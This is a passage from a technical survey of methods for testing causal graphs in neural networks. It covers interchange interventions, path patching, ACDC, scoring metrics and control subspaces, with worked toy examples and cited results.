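The write test can refute the claim that setting $g_1$ to its predicted value is enough to reproduce the effect of changing $h_1$. The test passes when $y = g_1$, since the output is 6 in both cases. When $y = h_1 + g_1$, writing to $g_1$ gives 7, but changing $h_1$ gives 9. The edge weight is correct here, and the test fails only because $h_1$ also reaches the output directly. A wrong weight could cause the same failure, so the experimenter needs a read test to distinguish the two causes.

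Szablewski and Masiak (2025), in *Activation Transport Operators*, fitted a linear map that predicts a language model's residual stream at one layer from its value at the same token several layers earlier. They then removed the earlier state, wrote the whole predicted state into the later layer, and measured how much perplexity rose (higher perplexity means the model predicts text less well). For gaps of fewer than five layers, the rise was less than 1.2% of the rise caused by setting the later state to zero. For a gap of ten layers, it was 7.1%. Zeroing is a lenient standard, since even a poor prediction of the state should do better. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) replaces a single layer's output in a similar way and then adds back the true outputs of selected components.

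A good result in such an experiment doesn't show that the earlier state causes the later one. Szablewski and Masiak fitted their map to ordinary runs, so its predictions can rest on correlations. In the two-direction layer described earlier, a fitted map could predict the downstream "French" feature perfectly from the upstream feature that the layer erases, and the model would work normally with that prediction inserted. To test the edge, the experimenter must insert the prediction for a *changed* upstream feature and compare the result with a run in which that feature really changed.

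The clamp test can refute the claim that all of the effect passes through $g_1$. Clamping removes the whole effect if $y = g_1$, but leaves an effect of 2 if $y = h_1 + g_1$. The test does not check the edge weight, so when $y = g_1$, a graph that gave the edge a weight of 20 instead of 2 would also pass. The test is also useless on prompts where transplanting $h_1$ leaves the output unchanged, because there is no effect to remove.

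In the last column, changing $h_1$ raises the output by 16, but the write test raises it by only 4 and the clamp test also leaves an increase of 4. The remaining 8 appears only when $h_1$ and $g_1$ change together. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (2026) likewise divides a total effect into a part through the component, a part around it and an interaction. It concludes that the effect measured by patching a component depends on the rest of the model as well as on that component's activation.

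Kadu and colleagues measured this interaction for two attention heads in GPT-2 small that help the model complete a sentence with the correct one of two names. They ran all four combinations of base and replaced outputs, matching the four rows of the table. When $y = h_1 g_1$, changing $g_1$ from 2 to 6 raises $y$ by 4 if $h_1$ has its base value, but by 12 after the transplant. In GPT-2 small, changing the earlier head altered the later head's effect by only 2.62% of its typical size in the median run. For these two heads, an effect measured with the earlier head unchanged would still be nearly right after that head had changed. A replication on 24 new prompts met the size criteria set in advance, but Kadu and colleagues call the finding exploratory because their comparison with control heads was inconclusive.

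### From single edges to whole algorithms

Often the hypothesis is that the network carries out a particular algorithm, with several variables and arrows between them. The theory of causal abstraction defines when that is true. Researchers first align each variable in the algorithm with a part of the network. Let $i$ be an intervention on the network, $L_i$ the network's state after it, and $H_{\omega(i)}$ the algorithm's state after the corresponding intervention $\omega(i)$. If $\tau$ translates network states into values of the algorithm's variables, the algorithm is a faithful simplification when

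$$\tau(L_i) = H_{\omega(i)}$$

for every intervention under consideration. In other words, changing the network and then translating the result gives the same outcome as translating the change and then running the algorithm.

Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with a task on two pairs of shapes. The answer is "true" if both pairs match or neither does. The natural algorithm has one variable for whether the left pair matches and another for whether the right pair does, and it compares the two. If the base input is two pentagons followed by a triangle and a square, only the left pair matches, so the answer is "false". Replacing the right-hand variable with its value from a donor input whose right pair matches changes the algorithm's answer to "true". The network's answer should also become "true" when the experimenter transplants the donor's activations into the neurons aligned with that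 variable. Three shapes allow only 81 inputs, or 6,561 combinations of base and donor for each variable, so Geiger and colleagues could check every combination in a small network whose weights they had set by hand.

Trained networks rarely match an algorithm exactly. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the proportion of transplants after which the two give the same answer:

$$\mathrm{IIA} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{(b,d)} \mathbf{1}\big[\,\text{network's answer after the transplant} = \text{algorithm's answer after the exchange}\,\big]$$

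The sum runs over $N$ pairs of base and donor inputs, and $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 when the statement inside is true and 0 otherwise. The score needs a baseline because a transplant that has no effect can still agree with the algorithm. In the shapes task, this happens whenever the variable has the same value in both inputs. If matching and non-matching pairs are equally common, a transplant with no effect gets an IIA of 50%.

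IIA is also a weaker test of edges than its definition suggests because, as Muratore and Mathis observe, it compares only final answers. Two algorithms with different arrows between their intermediate variables can give the same answers after every exchange that researchers try, so testing an arrow still requires reading the downstream variable inside the network.

### How distributed alignment search learns the subspace

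All of this assumes that the researcher knows $P$. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) shows why choosing individual neurons may not work. Its example is a tiny network that outputs "true" only if both its inputs are 1. The network rotates the inputs by 20 degrees to get the values of two neurons, adds those values, subtracts 1.8, and outputs "true" if the result is positive.

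The base input (0, 1) gives neuron values of −0.34 and 0.94, and the donor (1, 1) gives 0.60 and 1.28. Replacing the base's first input with the donor's should change the answer from "false" to "true". Copying only the first neuron gives 0.60 + 0.94 − 1.8 = −0.26, which is still "false". The first input moves the state along the direction (0.94, 0.34), and a transplant along that direction gives 0.60 + 1.28 − 1.8 = 0.08, which is "true". With the donor (1, 0), copying only the first neuron happens to give the right answer, so success on one pair is weak evidence that this neuron alone represents the first input.

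Distributed alignment search finds such directions by gradient descent. The researcher chooses a layer, an algorithm and the number of dimensions $k$ for each variable. For many pairs of inputs, the algorithm supplies the answer $a(b,d)$ that the network should give after the exchange. The method then minimises

$$\sum_{(b,d)} \mathrm{CE}\Big(N_b\big(h_b + PP^{\top}(h_d - h_b)\big),\; a(b,d)\Big),$$

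where $N_b(\cdot)$ is the network's output on the base input after the transplant and CE is the cross-entropy, a standard penalty for giving the correct answer a low probability. The columns of $P$ are $k$ columns of a rotation matrix. Training adjusts only this matrix, and the network's weights stay fixed.

On a version of the equality task with random vectors as objects, the method reached an IIA of 1.00 in the first layer of a trained network, while a search over groups of neurons reached only 0.60. These are the best of three runs, scored on the training pairs, so they indicate what the method can find but not how well it generalises. In a check on networks with random weights, the method couldn't raise the IIA above chance in small networks, but it could when the hidden layer was far larger than the input. A high score can thus come partly from the method's own search. *Whose Effect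 Is It?* (2026) analyses learned subspaces whose effects exceed those of transplanting the whole state.

A perfect score can also hide a mistake about which variable a subspace represents. In BERT, an older language model, the method found a subspace with an IIA of 1.00 for whether one word entails another, as "dog" entails "mammal". Dividing this subspace further showed that it consisted almost entirely of two parts, one for the identity of each word. Copying both words has the same effect on the answer as copying the relation between them. A graph with a node for "entailment" at that layer would therefore place the comparison of the two words too early.

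Distributed alignment search requires an algorithm that supplies the correct answer for every transplant. Muratore and Mathis relax this requirement by having the researcher list the possible answers and state how a transplant should change them. For example, the researcher might state that the model should choose whichever option position was correct in the donor question. The expected answers come from the model's own outputs, including its mistakes. On a public benchmark, their method worked about as well as supervised alignment with the same amount of data and training.

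### Scoring the agreement

After testing $n$ edges, a researcher has predicted effects $p_1,\dots,p_n$ and measured effects $m_1,\dots,m_n$. Four scores are useful for comparing them.

The linear (Pearson) correlation is

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (p_i-\bar p)(m_i-\bar m)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (p_i-\bar p)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (m_i-\bar m)^2}},$$

where $\bar p$ and $\bar m$ are the averages. It equals 1 if the points lie on any rising straight line. The rank (Spearman) correlation applies the same formula to the positions of the values in order of size, so it equals 1 whenever the two lists have the same order. Sign agreement is the share of edges for which $p_i$ and $m_i$ are both positive or both negative. The relative error is $\lVert p-m\rVert / \lVert m\rVert$, the size of the error divided by the size of the true change. It also works for a single edge between subspaces, where $p$ and $m$ are the predicted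 and measured changes in the downstream vector.

Suppose the measured effects are 1, 2, −3 and 4.

| Predicted effects | Rank correlation | Linear correlation | Sign agreement | Relative error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 20, −30, 40 | 1 | 1 | 100% | 9 |
| 0.1, 0.2, −0.3, 0.4 | 1 | 1 | 100% | 0.9 |
| 6, 7, 2, 9 | 1 | 1 | 75% | 1.83 |
| 0, 0, 0, 0 | undefined | undefined | 0% | 1 |

In the first two rows, every prediction is wrong by a factor of ten, yet both correlations and the sign agreement are perfect. Only the relative error shows the problem. Predicting no effect anywhere gives a relative error of 1, so the graph in the first row is far worse than having no graph, and the graph in the second row is only slightly better than having none.

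Correlations can also understate how accurate predictions are. If the measured effects are 10.1, 10.0 and 9.9 and the predictions are 9.9, 10.0 and 10.1, both correlations are −1, although the relative error is under 2%. Rank correlation is enough for choosing which edges to examine first, but deciding how far to turn a feature down requires accurate effect sizes.

Published tests often don't check the overall size of effects. *DifFRACT* (2026), which traces features in an image generator, switches off each of 30 features in turn and measures the change in the other 29, giving 870 pairs per graph. It then reports rank and linear correlations between absolute values, so the test doesn't check overall size or sign.

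*Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* does check signs. The signs of the edge weights and measured effects agreed for nearly 100% of the edges tested, but these were the 40 strongest in each graph, for which the sign is presumably easiest to get right. The edge weights include the source feature's coefficient, but the experiment pushes every source feature by one unit, whatever its coefficient. Two features with coefficients of 5 and 0.5 could therefore have the same measured effect and edge weights that differ tenfold. Even weights computed from exact derivatives might not correlate perfectly with the measured effects, and the scores can't show whether the weights have the right size.

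The prediction and the measurement have to refer to the same change. In a model of the fly's visual system, *FlyHack* (2026) compares three ways of disabling a connection: replacing its signal with zero, with an average, or with its value on another input. Attribution scores ranked the important connections highly in every case, but the sizes of the scores were meaningful only for the replacement they were designed to predict. The same applies to transplants, because an attribution graph's edge weight predicts the effect of removing the upstream feature completely. If the feature's coefficient in the donor run is half its coefficient in the base run, a transplant will have half that effect, and the weight will look twice as large as it should be even if it is correct.

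## Separating the effect of one edge from all other routes

When a transplant upstream changes a node downstream, the change may have arrived by any route through the layers between them. To test a single edge, an experimenter has to block the other routes or work out what they contribute.

### Total, direct and mediated effects

Consider three nodes, where

$$b = 2a, \qquad c = 3a + b.$$

Raising $a$ by 1 raises $b$ by 2 and $c$ by 5, so the total effect of $a$ on $c$ is 5. If we hold $b$ at its old value, $c$ rises by only 3, which is the direct effect. If we instead leave $a$ alone and raise $b$ by 2, $c$ rises by 2, which is the effect mediated by $b$. A simple transplant of $a$ measures the total effect, so a researcher who compared the resulting 5 with an edge weight of 3 would reject a correct weight.

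Other formulas for $c$ cause worse mistakes. If $c = b$, the transplant raises $c$ by 2 even though there is no edge from $a$ to $c$. If $c = b - 2a$, there is an edge with a weight of −2, but $c$ doesn't change because the effects of the two routes cancel.

Researchers determine which effects count as direct when they choose the graph's nodes and possible connections, as Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) point out in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*. In a graph with no node for $b$, the correct weight from $a$ to $c$ would be 5.

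With nonlinear functions, the mediated effect needs a more careful definition. Pearl (2013), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, observes that holding the intermediate variables constant isolates the direct effect, but that holding variables constant cannot isolate the indirect one. Pearl's solution is to give each variable a value that it would naturally take in one of the two situations. Suppose $a$ changes from $a_0$ to $a_1$, and $b$ would then change from $b_0$ to $b_1$. Following the formulas in *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2019), a later paper with the same main title, the effects are

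$$\begin{aligned}
\text{total} &= c(a_1,b_1) - c(a_0,b_0)\\
\text{natural direct} &= c(a_1,b_0) - c(a_0,b_0)\\
\text{natural indirect} &= c(a_0,b_1) - c(a_0,b_0).
\end{aligned}$$

A clamp test measures the second quantity, and a write test measures the third if the experimenter writes in the right value. The two add up to the total in the linear example, but not when they interact, as in the earlier case of $y = h_1 g_1$.

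### Path patching in four passes

Clamping one intermediate node is easy, but GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, and many of them may lie between the two ends of an edge. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, introduced path patching to deal with this. They studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences that name two people and then repeat one of the names. For example, if a sentence introduces Mary and John and ends with "John gave a drink to", the model continues with "Mary". Their donor prompts were the same sentences with three unrelated names. To measure how a sender head affects a receiver, such as the query of a later head, they ran the model four times:

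1. Run the donor prompt and store the activations.
2. Run the base prompt and store the activations.
3. Run the base prompt with the sender's output set to its donor value and all other heads' outputs held at their base values. Recompute the MLPs and the normalisation, and record the value that the receiver would take.
4. Run the base prompt again, changing only the receiver, which gets the value recorded in pass 3. Recompute everything after it and measure the change in the output.

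The third pass is a read test with the other heads clamped. The fourth is a write test that uses a measured value instead of a predicted one. A researcher checking an edge weight needs the change in the receiver from the third pass. Wang and colleagues reported the result of the fourth pass, which is the change in the logit difference between the two names, averaged over more than 200 pairs of prompts. That result combines the sender's effect on the receiver with the receiver's importance for the answer, so a head could greatly alter the receiver's query and still score close to zero.

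They started from the output and worked backwards. Replacing any one of three heads in layers 9 and 10 sharply reduced the model's preference for the correct name. These heads attend to a name and copy it. Path patching was then repeated with those heads' queries as the receivers, and it pointed to four earlier heads that steer the copying heads away from the repeated name. Further steps and other experiments produced a graph of 26 heads.

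Because the third pass recomputes the MLPs, the sender's change can reach the receiver through an MLP, and path patching counts that route as direct. If $b$ in the example were an attention head, the method would find a direct effect of 3. If $b$ were an MLP, it would find 5. Ferrando and colleagues illustrate the two routes with a one-layer model, in which the attention output $A$ appears twice in the formula for the logits:

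$$\text{logits} = W A + W\,\mathrm{MLP}(A + x) + W x$$

Here $x$ is the initial vector, $W$ converts vectors to logits, and normalisation is left out. Replacing only the first $A$ gives the direct effect, and replacing only the second gives the effect through the MLP. The four-pass method replaces both. The MLPs matter in GPT-2 small. Wang and colleagues could disable any single MLP after the first layer without much harm, but disabling all of those together left the model unable to do the task.

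Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extended the method to any set of paths, with any components as nodes. They write out the network's formula in full, so that each path gets its own copy of the input. A network with two layers $f_0$ and $f_1$, each with a skip connection (which adds a layer's input to its output), becomes

$$f_1\big(f_0(x_3) + x_2\big) + f_0(x_1) + x_0.$$

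In an ordinary run, all four copies of the input are identical. If the experimenter sets $x_3$ to the donor input and the other three to the base input, the result shows whether the second layer uses what the first layer wrote. Transplanting the first layer's output would also change the term $f_0(x_1)$, through which that output goes straight to the end.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues used this method to test the standard account of induction heads in a small two-layer model. In this account, a first-layer head marks each token with the token before it, and an induction head in the second layer uses these marks to find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed. They kept only the paths in this account and fed a different text into all other paths through two induction heads. On a scale where 0% is no better than assuming that these heads don't matter and 100% reproduces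 the model's loss on every token, the account scored 28.2%. Much of the shortfall came from first-layer heads that attend partly to their own position, which gives the induction heads a second route to the same token. Adding these routes and a few others raised the score to 73.5%. A diagram of the standard account would therefore have the right heads and several correct edges, but it would omit routes that carry a large part of the effect.

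### Automating the search

Conmy and colleagues count 32,000 edges in GPT-2 small, far too many to test by hand. Their algorithm, ACDC, starts at the output and works backwards. At each node, it tests the incoming edges one at a time by replacing what the earlier component sends along that edge with the value from the donor run. If this moves the model's output distribution away from the original by less than a set threshold, ACDC leaves the replacement in place and drops the edge from the graph. In one test, ACDC kept 68 of the 32,000 edges, all of which earlier researchers had already found by hand.

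ACDC treats MLPs as nodes, so a route through an MLP now counts as mediated rather than direct. The 2026 survey by Barez and colleagues also defines path patching this way, as replacing the signal between two components and measuring the change in the output. Two papers can therefore both report a "direct effect" from path patching but measure different quantities.

Like the fourth pass above, ACDC evaluates an edge by its effect on the output, so it cuts an edge that strongly changes a downstream node if that node has no influence on the task. This suits the goal of finding the parts relevant to a behaviour. However, a missing edge isn't evidence that the upstream node has no influence on the downstream one, and ACDC doesn't test the weights of the edges it keeps.

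Edge attribution patching replaces the separate runs with a derivative. The estimated effect of the edge from $i$ to $j$ is

$$\big(z_i^{\text{donor}} - z_i^{\text{base}}\big)^{\top}\,\frac{\partial M}{\partial\,\mathrm{in}_j},$$

where $z_i$ is the output of component $i$, $\mathrm{in}_j$ is the input of component $j$, and $M$ is the measure of performance. Two forward passes and one backward pass are enough to score every edge. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, found that it identified known circuits better than ACDC, although it only approximates the same intervention. They recommend using it first and then running ACDC on what remains. A variant called EAP-IG averages the derivative over several points because, as *Beyond Patching* (2026) explains, a single derivative underestimates an edge where the output is locally flat.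 Both versions score edges separately, so they leave out any interaction between two edges that enter the same input, which *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) defines as the difference between their joint effect and the sum of their separate effects.

Recent studies use all of these methods. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026) scores edges with EAP-IG to study how steering changes a model's refusals. *CircuitKIT* (2026) collects 13 discovery algorithms in one toolkit. *APP* (Andersen, Rudman and colleagues, 2025) still uses path patching, but only between attention heads, and first discards heads that look irrelevant, which reduces the computation by 60 to 93%. *Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (Nguyen, Dang and Inoue, 2026) uses path patching to measure how much information passes between pairs of heads when a model reasons step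 by step.

### When unselected edges carry the effect

Even a graph of individual edges can get credit for edges it doesn't contain. Suppose a graph of the three-node example includes the edges from $a$ to $b$ and from $b$ to $c$, but omits the one from $a$ to $c$. Let $a$ be 1 in the base run and 0 in the donor run, so $c$ is 5 in the base run and 0 in the donor run. A strict rule for evaluating the graph keeps base values on its own edges and puts donor values on all others. The missing edge then contributes nothing, and $c$ is 2. A looser rule keeps base values on every edge that leaves a component if the graph includes at least one of them. Since the graph includes the edge from $a$ to $b$, the edge from $a$ to $c$ also keeps its base value, so $c$ is 5 and the graph gets a perfect score even though it lacks the most important edge.

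Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, call these rules edge-level and source-level evaluation and measured the difference between them. They used five language models from the Pythia family, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The task was to continue a repeated sequence of random words. For example, after "A B C D ... A B C", the model should predict "D". They ran ACDC three times per model in each of five conditions, which used common words, rare words and other mixtures, and got 75 graphs.

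They then evaluated the core of edges that ACDC had selected in all five conditions. Depending on the model, the core's accuracy was between 0.12 and 0.62 at edge level, but between 0.51 and 0.99 at source level. The difference was 0.22 for the smallest model and 0.85 for the largest. The core lacked edges that the task needs. Adding the edges found in at least three of the five conditions closed at least 99% of the gap in edge-level accuracy between the core and the complete graphs in every model but the smallest. With only the source-level scores, the core would have seemed nearly sufficient.

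The search methods also perform differently under the stricter rule. In the four larger models, EAP-IG's graphs recovered only 2 to 15% of the model's accuracy, compared with 79 to 99% for ACDC's graphs with the same number of edges. Bayat Makou and colleagues suggest that ranking edges independently can select a set that doesn't connect into a working graph. Edge attribution patching beat ACDC at finding the edges of known circuits, but success on that test evidently doesn't guarantee finding a set of edges that works alone.

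According to Bayat Makou and colleagues, most circuit studies evaluate whole components or sources. Wang and colleagues, for example, traced individual connections between heads but checked the finished graph by disabling the heads outside it, which leaves every connection among the remaining heads intact. Andersen and colleagues evaluate their graphs the same way. *MechRL* (2026), which trains an agent to remove edges from GPT-2 small, follows the strict rule of overwriting every edge outside the graph.

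### The skip connection

In a graph of components, the skip connection is simply the wire that carries one component's output to another. When the nodes are parts of the residual stream itself, it becomes a rival explanation for nearly every result. Write a layer as

$$h_{\text{next}} = h + u(h),$$

where $u(h)$ is the update, the combined output of the attention and MLP blocks. A transplant in the subspace spanned by the columns of $P$ changes the state by $\delta = PP^{\top}(h_d - h_b)$. One layer later, the state differs from the base run by

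$$\big[h_b + \delta + u(h_b + \delta)\big] - \big[h_b + u(h_b)\big] = \delta + \big[u(h_b + \delta) - u(h_b)\big].$$

If the transplant doesn't change what the layer computes, the last bracket is zero and the difference is exactly $\delta$. Since $\delta$ lies in the subspace spanned by $P$, all of it reappears in that subspace one layer later. This holds for any choice of $P$, including directions picked at random.

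The prediction has the same problem. The weight matrix between an upstream subspace $P$ and a downstream subspace $Q$ splits into two terms, just as the weights between features did:

$$Q^{\top}JP = Q^{\top}P + Q^{\top}J_{\text{blocks}}P.$$

When $Q$ and $P$ are the same, the first term is the identity matrix. A graph could therefore link every subspace to itself with a weight of 1 and predict most of the measured changes without describing any computation. Suppose the update's response is 0.2 times as long as $\delta$ and perpendicular to it. Predicting only that $\delta$ will persist gives a relative error of about 0.2 for the change in the whole state, but a relative error of 1 for the change in the update, because it predicts no change in the update.

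The skip connection carries much of the state in real models too. In *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth*, Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein (2026) cite measurements in which a linear map related the states of neighbouring layers almost perfectly, with a similarity above 0.99. Removing the part carried by the skip connection lowered this similarity substantially. Gahtan and colleagues also show that the states of different layers would look alike even if each layer's addition were unrelated to the others, because each state contains all the earlier additions.

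In an extreme case, a transplant only makes the state longer. Each block normalises its input, so the attention block's input at that position stays the same. *Chaos in reason* (2026) points out that the skip connection preserves this change in length, so the transplant reaches the next layer even though the attention block has not responded to it.

The right quantity to measure depends on what the edge represents. An edge may mean only that a feature persists, as many of the links in the flow graphs of Laptev and colleagues do. The experimenter should then measure the change in the whole state, which could show that the feature does not persist, since a layer can erase what it receives. If the edge means that the layer computes something from the feature, the experimenter must record the blocks' outputs and measure $u(h_b + \delta) - u(h_b)$.

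The two-direction layer from earlier shows how much these can differ. Its head writes $c - a$ along the direction $v$. Both $a$ and $c$ are 3 in the French sentence and 0 in the English one.

| Value copied from the English run | Change along $v$ carried by the skip connection | Change along $v$ in the update | Total change along $v$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ | −3 | +3 | 0 |
| $c$ | 0 | −3 | −3 |

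Copying $a$ leaves the downstream feature unchanged, so the upstream feature doesn't persist, but the layer does respond to $a$ with an output that exactly cancels it. Copying $c$ changes the downstream feature entirely through the update. An experimenter could avoid the skip connection by reading only directions perpendicular to the transplanted subspace, where $Q^{\top}P$ is zero. That would detect the effect of $c$ but miss the response to $a$, which the layer writes back along the same direction.

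Kim and Lim (2026), in *Functional Depth Is Learned*, apply the same subtraction to whole layers. For an earlier layer $i$ and a later layer $j$, they compute

$$u_j\big(h + u_i(h)\big) - u_j(h),$$

the change in layer $j$'s update when layer $i$'s output is present. In seven trained language models, the average length of this change for neighbouring layers was 0.52 to 0.80 times that of layer $j$'s actual update. These ratios aren't shares of the update, since the change can point in a different direction and even be longer than the update itself. They are still large enough to rule out the idea that neighbouring layers work almost independently. Kim and Lim also subtracted such changes from the running model, for groups of two to six layers. In all 35 combinations of model and group size, this harmed the model's predictions more than subtracting a random vector of the same length.

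However, the ratio was already 0.30 to 0.43 in the five Pythia models before training. A layer with random weights also responds to changes in its input, so a nonzero change in the update shows that the layer reacts to the transplant, but not that it has learned to use the transplanted information.

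## Random and matched control subspaces

When transplanting a subspace changes the downstream node, the edge between them may be the reason, or any change of that size at that layer and token position might have had the same effect. To rule out the second explanation, the experimenter repeats the transplant with a control subspace that has no role in the graph and compares the two effects.

Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) observed this kind of general disturbance in *Context or Knowledge*, where they edited the keys that a language model's attention heads had stored for earlier tokens. Adding a vector to the keys could change the model's answer to a later question even if the vector was random, so they switched to an edit that preserves each key's length.

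### How much a random subspace carries

Let $\delta = h_d - h_b$ be the difference between the donor and base states. Let the columns of $P$ span a random $k$-dimensional subspace, with no direction more likely than any other. Averaged over all such subspaces, the matrix $PP^{\top}$ treats every direction alike, so the average must be a multiple of the identity matrix, $cI$. The trace of $PP^{\top}$ (the sum of its diagonal entries) is always $k$, and the trace of $cI$ is $cd$. Therefore $c = k/d$, and

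$$\mathbb{E}\big[PP^{\top}\big] = \frac{k}{d}\,I, \qquad \mathbb{E}\,\lVert PP^{\top}\delta\rVert^2 = \delta^{\top}\,\mathbb{E}\big[PP^{\top}\big]\,\delta = \frac{k}{d}\,\lVert\delta\rVert^2 .$$

On average, a random subspace contains a fraction $k/d$ of the difference's squared length. If the downstream node responds linearly with weights $w$, the average effect of transplanting only that subspace is $\tfrac{k}{d}\,w^{\top}\delta$, or $k/d$ of the effect of transplanting the whole state.

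In the three-coordinate layer from earlier, $g_1 = 2h_1$, the base state is (1, 0, 0) and the donor state is (3, 1, 0). Transplanting $h_1$ raises $g_1$ by 4, and transplanting along a random direction raises it by 4/3 on average, so the edge's effect is 3 times the control's. In a residual stream with 4,096 dimensions, the same edge would still raise $g_1$ by 4, but the random average would be 4/4096, or about 0.001, so the ratio would be 4,096. Many other directions that carry a noticeable part of the difference between the two states would also easily exceed the random average, so exceeding it is weak evidence for the edge.

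Sharma, Tiwari and colleagues measured effects close to $k/d$ in *Mechanistic Evidence for Spectral Structures in Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2026). They studied transformers trained on synthetic datasets to predict new values from example data points. In one experiment, the data points came from sine waves, and the donor and base waves had different frequencies. The score is 0 if the transplant doesn't change the prediction and 1 if the prediction becomes the donor's. The chosen directions are those most correlated with frequency.

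| Dimensions transplanted, out of 128 | Share $k/d$ | Effect of random directions | Effect of chosen directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.6% | 0.018 | 0.592 |
| 8 | 6.3% | 0.066 | 0.676 |
| 16 | 12.5% | 0.149 | 0.689 |
| 32 | 25% | 0.326 | 0.977 |
| 128 | 100% | 0.999 | 0.999 |

With two dimensions, the chosen directions have more than 30 times the effect of random ones. With 32 dimensions, the ratio is only 3, although the gap between the two effects is slightly larger. The ratio mostly reflects how small the control's effect is, so it is better to report both effects.

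### From weaker to stronger controls

The table lists the usual controls, roughly from weak to strong. The last is for testing many features or edges at once.

| Control | What it shares with the tested change | What can still differ |
|---|---|---|
| Random subspace | Layer, position, operation and number of dimensions | Size of the change |
| Norm-matched random direction | Size of the change as well | Whether activations ever vary in that direction |
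| Direction drawn with the activations' covariance | The directions in which activations vary most | Whether the model ever produces that combination |
| Difference between two real activations | A combination that the model does produce | How much of this donor–base difference it carries |
| Subspace matched for its share of the difference | Share of the donor–base difference | Whether it corresponds to any feature |
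| Unrelated feature | A learned feature, changed by the same amount | The feature's role in the graph |
| Random features or edges with the same counts per layer | Number and location | Which features or edges they are |

A norm-matched control changes the state by the same distance (norm) as the tested transplant. In the 4,096-dimensional version of the example, transplanting $h_1$ moves the state by a distance of 2. Moving it the same distance in a random direction changes $g_1$ by about 0.05 in absolute value, on average. This is fifty times the effect of an ordinary random transplant, but still far below the change of 4 from transplanting $h_1$.

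The effects of random norm-matched vectors aren't always negligible. In another experiment, Afendulev and colleagues added a vector to make a model answer from a document instead of from memory. On OLMo-3-7B, a small open language model, this switched the answer in 85% of cases, but random vectors of the same length also switched it in 24%. Without that comparison, a reader would attribute the full 85% to the vector's direction.

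When a transplant covers several token positions, a control can match the total norm of the change or the norm at each position. If the tested change has norms of 3 and 4 at two positions, its total norm is √(3² + 4²) = 5, and a control could match that total by putting all of its change at one position. *Strength Controls Change How Interventions Compare Across Sparse Autoencoder Codes* (2026) compares the two methods. It measures norms after rounding the new activation to 16-bit numbers and rejects any control that is off by more than 0.1%.

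### When a better baseline removed the effect

A random perturbation of the right length may still point in a direction in which activations hardly vary, and the model may barely react to it. This once led researchers to conclude, mistakenly, that the errors of sparse autoencoders were unusually harmful. Replacing an activation in GPT-2 small with its sparse autoencoder reconstruction had changed the model's predictions much more than moving the activation the same distance in a random direction.

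Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, repeated the comparison with better controls. One control direction was the difference between two random activations generated with the same mean and covariance as real ones, and the other was the difference between two real activations. Both affected the predictions more than ordinary random directions did. At layer 6, sparse autoencoder errors had almost the same effect as the covariance-matched control, although the agreement varied by layer. Most of the apparent harm had come from the weakness of the original control.

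The better controls also changed the results for features. Feature directions from all the sparse autoencoders affected the output more than ordinary random directions did. Compared with the covariance-matched control, some had a larger effect and others a smaller one, depending on the type of autoencoder and how many features it uses at once.

Lee and Heimersheim also found a flaw in an earlier baseline, which moved from the base activation $h_b$ towards another activation $x$. Moving along $x - h_b$ removes part of the base activation, which has a strong effect by itself. Directions such as sparse autoencoder features don't necessarily subtract $h_b$, so they left it out of their controls.

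For transplants, the same reasoning leads to the opposite choice, because the change $h_d - h_b$ subtracts the base state and a fair control should too. The control can use a second donor run in which the variable being tested has the same value as in the base run. If the base prompt is about Dallas and the donor prompt is about Oakland, the control donor could be a prompt about Houston, since the state is still Texas. Afendulev and colleagues ran controls of this type, with donors that should leave the model's answer the same, and none of the answers changed.

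### Matching the share of the difference

The main experiment in *Context or Knowledge* shows why it also helps to match the share of the difference. A model reads a one-sentence document, answers a question, and then reports whether the answer came from the document or from its own knowledge. Two runs can have the same question and answer ("Paris") but different documents. The model reports the document as its source if the document states the answer, and its own knowledge if the document is irrelevant.

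Afendulev and colleagues copied the stored keys and values for the question and answer tokens from one run (the donor) to the other, and the report switched every time. To find which part of the keys and values caused the switch, they averaged the difference between the two kinds of run. This gave a direction for each layer, separately for question and answer tokens and for keys and values. They fitted these directions on some types of fact, such as capitals, and tested them on others. The table shows how often the report switched when they copied only the parts of the donor's keys and values along certain directions.

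| Part copied from the donor | OLMo-3-7B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Selected directions | 97.9% | 100% |
| Subspace matched for share of the difference | 0% | 2.6% |
| Single direction of greatest remaining variation | 0% | 0% |
| Random directions | 0% | 0% |

The last row would be weak evidence by itself, since the random directions may have failed only because they changed so little. On the test facts, they carried less than 1% of the difference between the runs, while the selected directions carried 12 to 36%.

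The matched subspace addresses this objection. Afendulev and colleagues removed the selected direction from the differences between runs, then built the subspace from the directions in which the remaining differences varied most, adding directions until together they carried at least as much of the total difference as the selected direction. The median number of dimensions needed ranged from 3 to 186, compared with one for the selected direction. They did the matching on the fitting data, so it was only approximate on the test facts. In Qwen3-8B, the matched subspace carried more of the difference on the test facts than the selected directions did (49% against 36% for keys, and 19% against 16% for values), but it switched only 2.6% of reports.

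Afendulev and colleagues also ran a clamp test, with consistent results. When they transplanted everything except the selected directions, which they held at their base values, only 1.1% of reports switched in OLMo-3-7B and none in Qwen3-8B. When they held the matched subspace instead, 100% of reports still switched in OLMo-3-7B and 94.7% in Qwen3-8B.

These results rule out the size of the change as an explanation, but they don't show that the selected directions represent only the source of the answer. The matched subspace is perpendicular to the average difference between the two kinds of run, so the selected directions capture anything that consistently distinguishes them. The experiment also measures the outcome in the model's final report, so it identifies a part of the state that matters but doesn't test an edge from that part to a particular later node.

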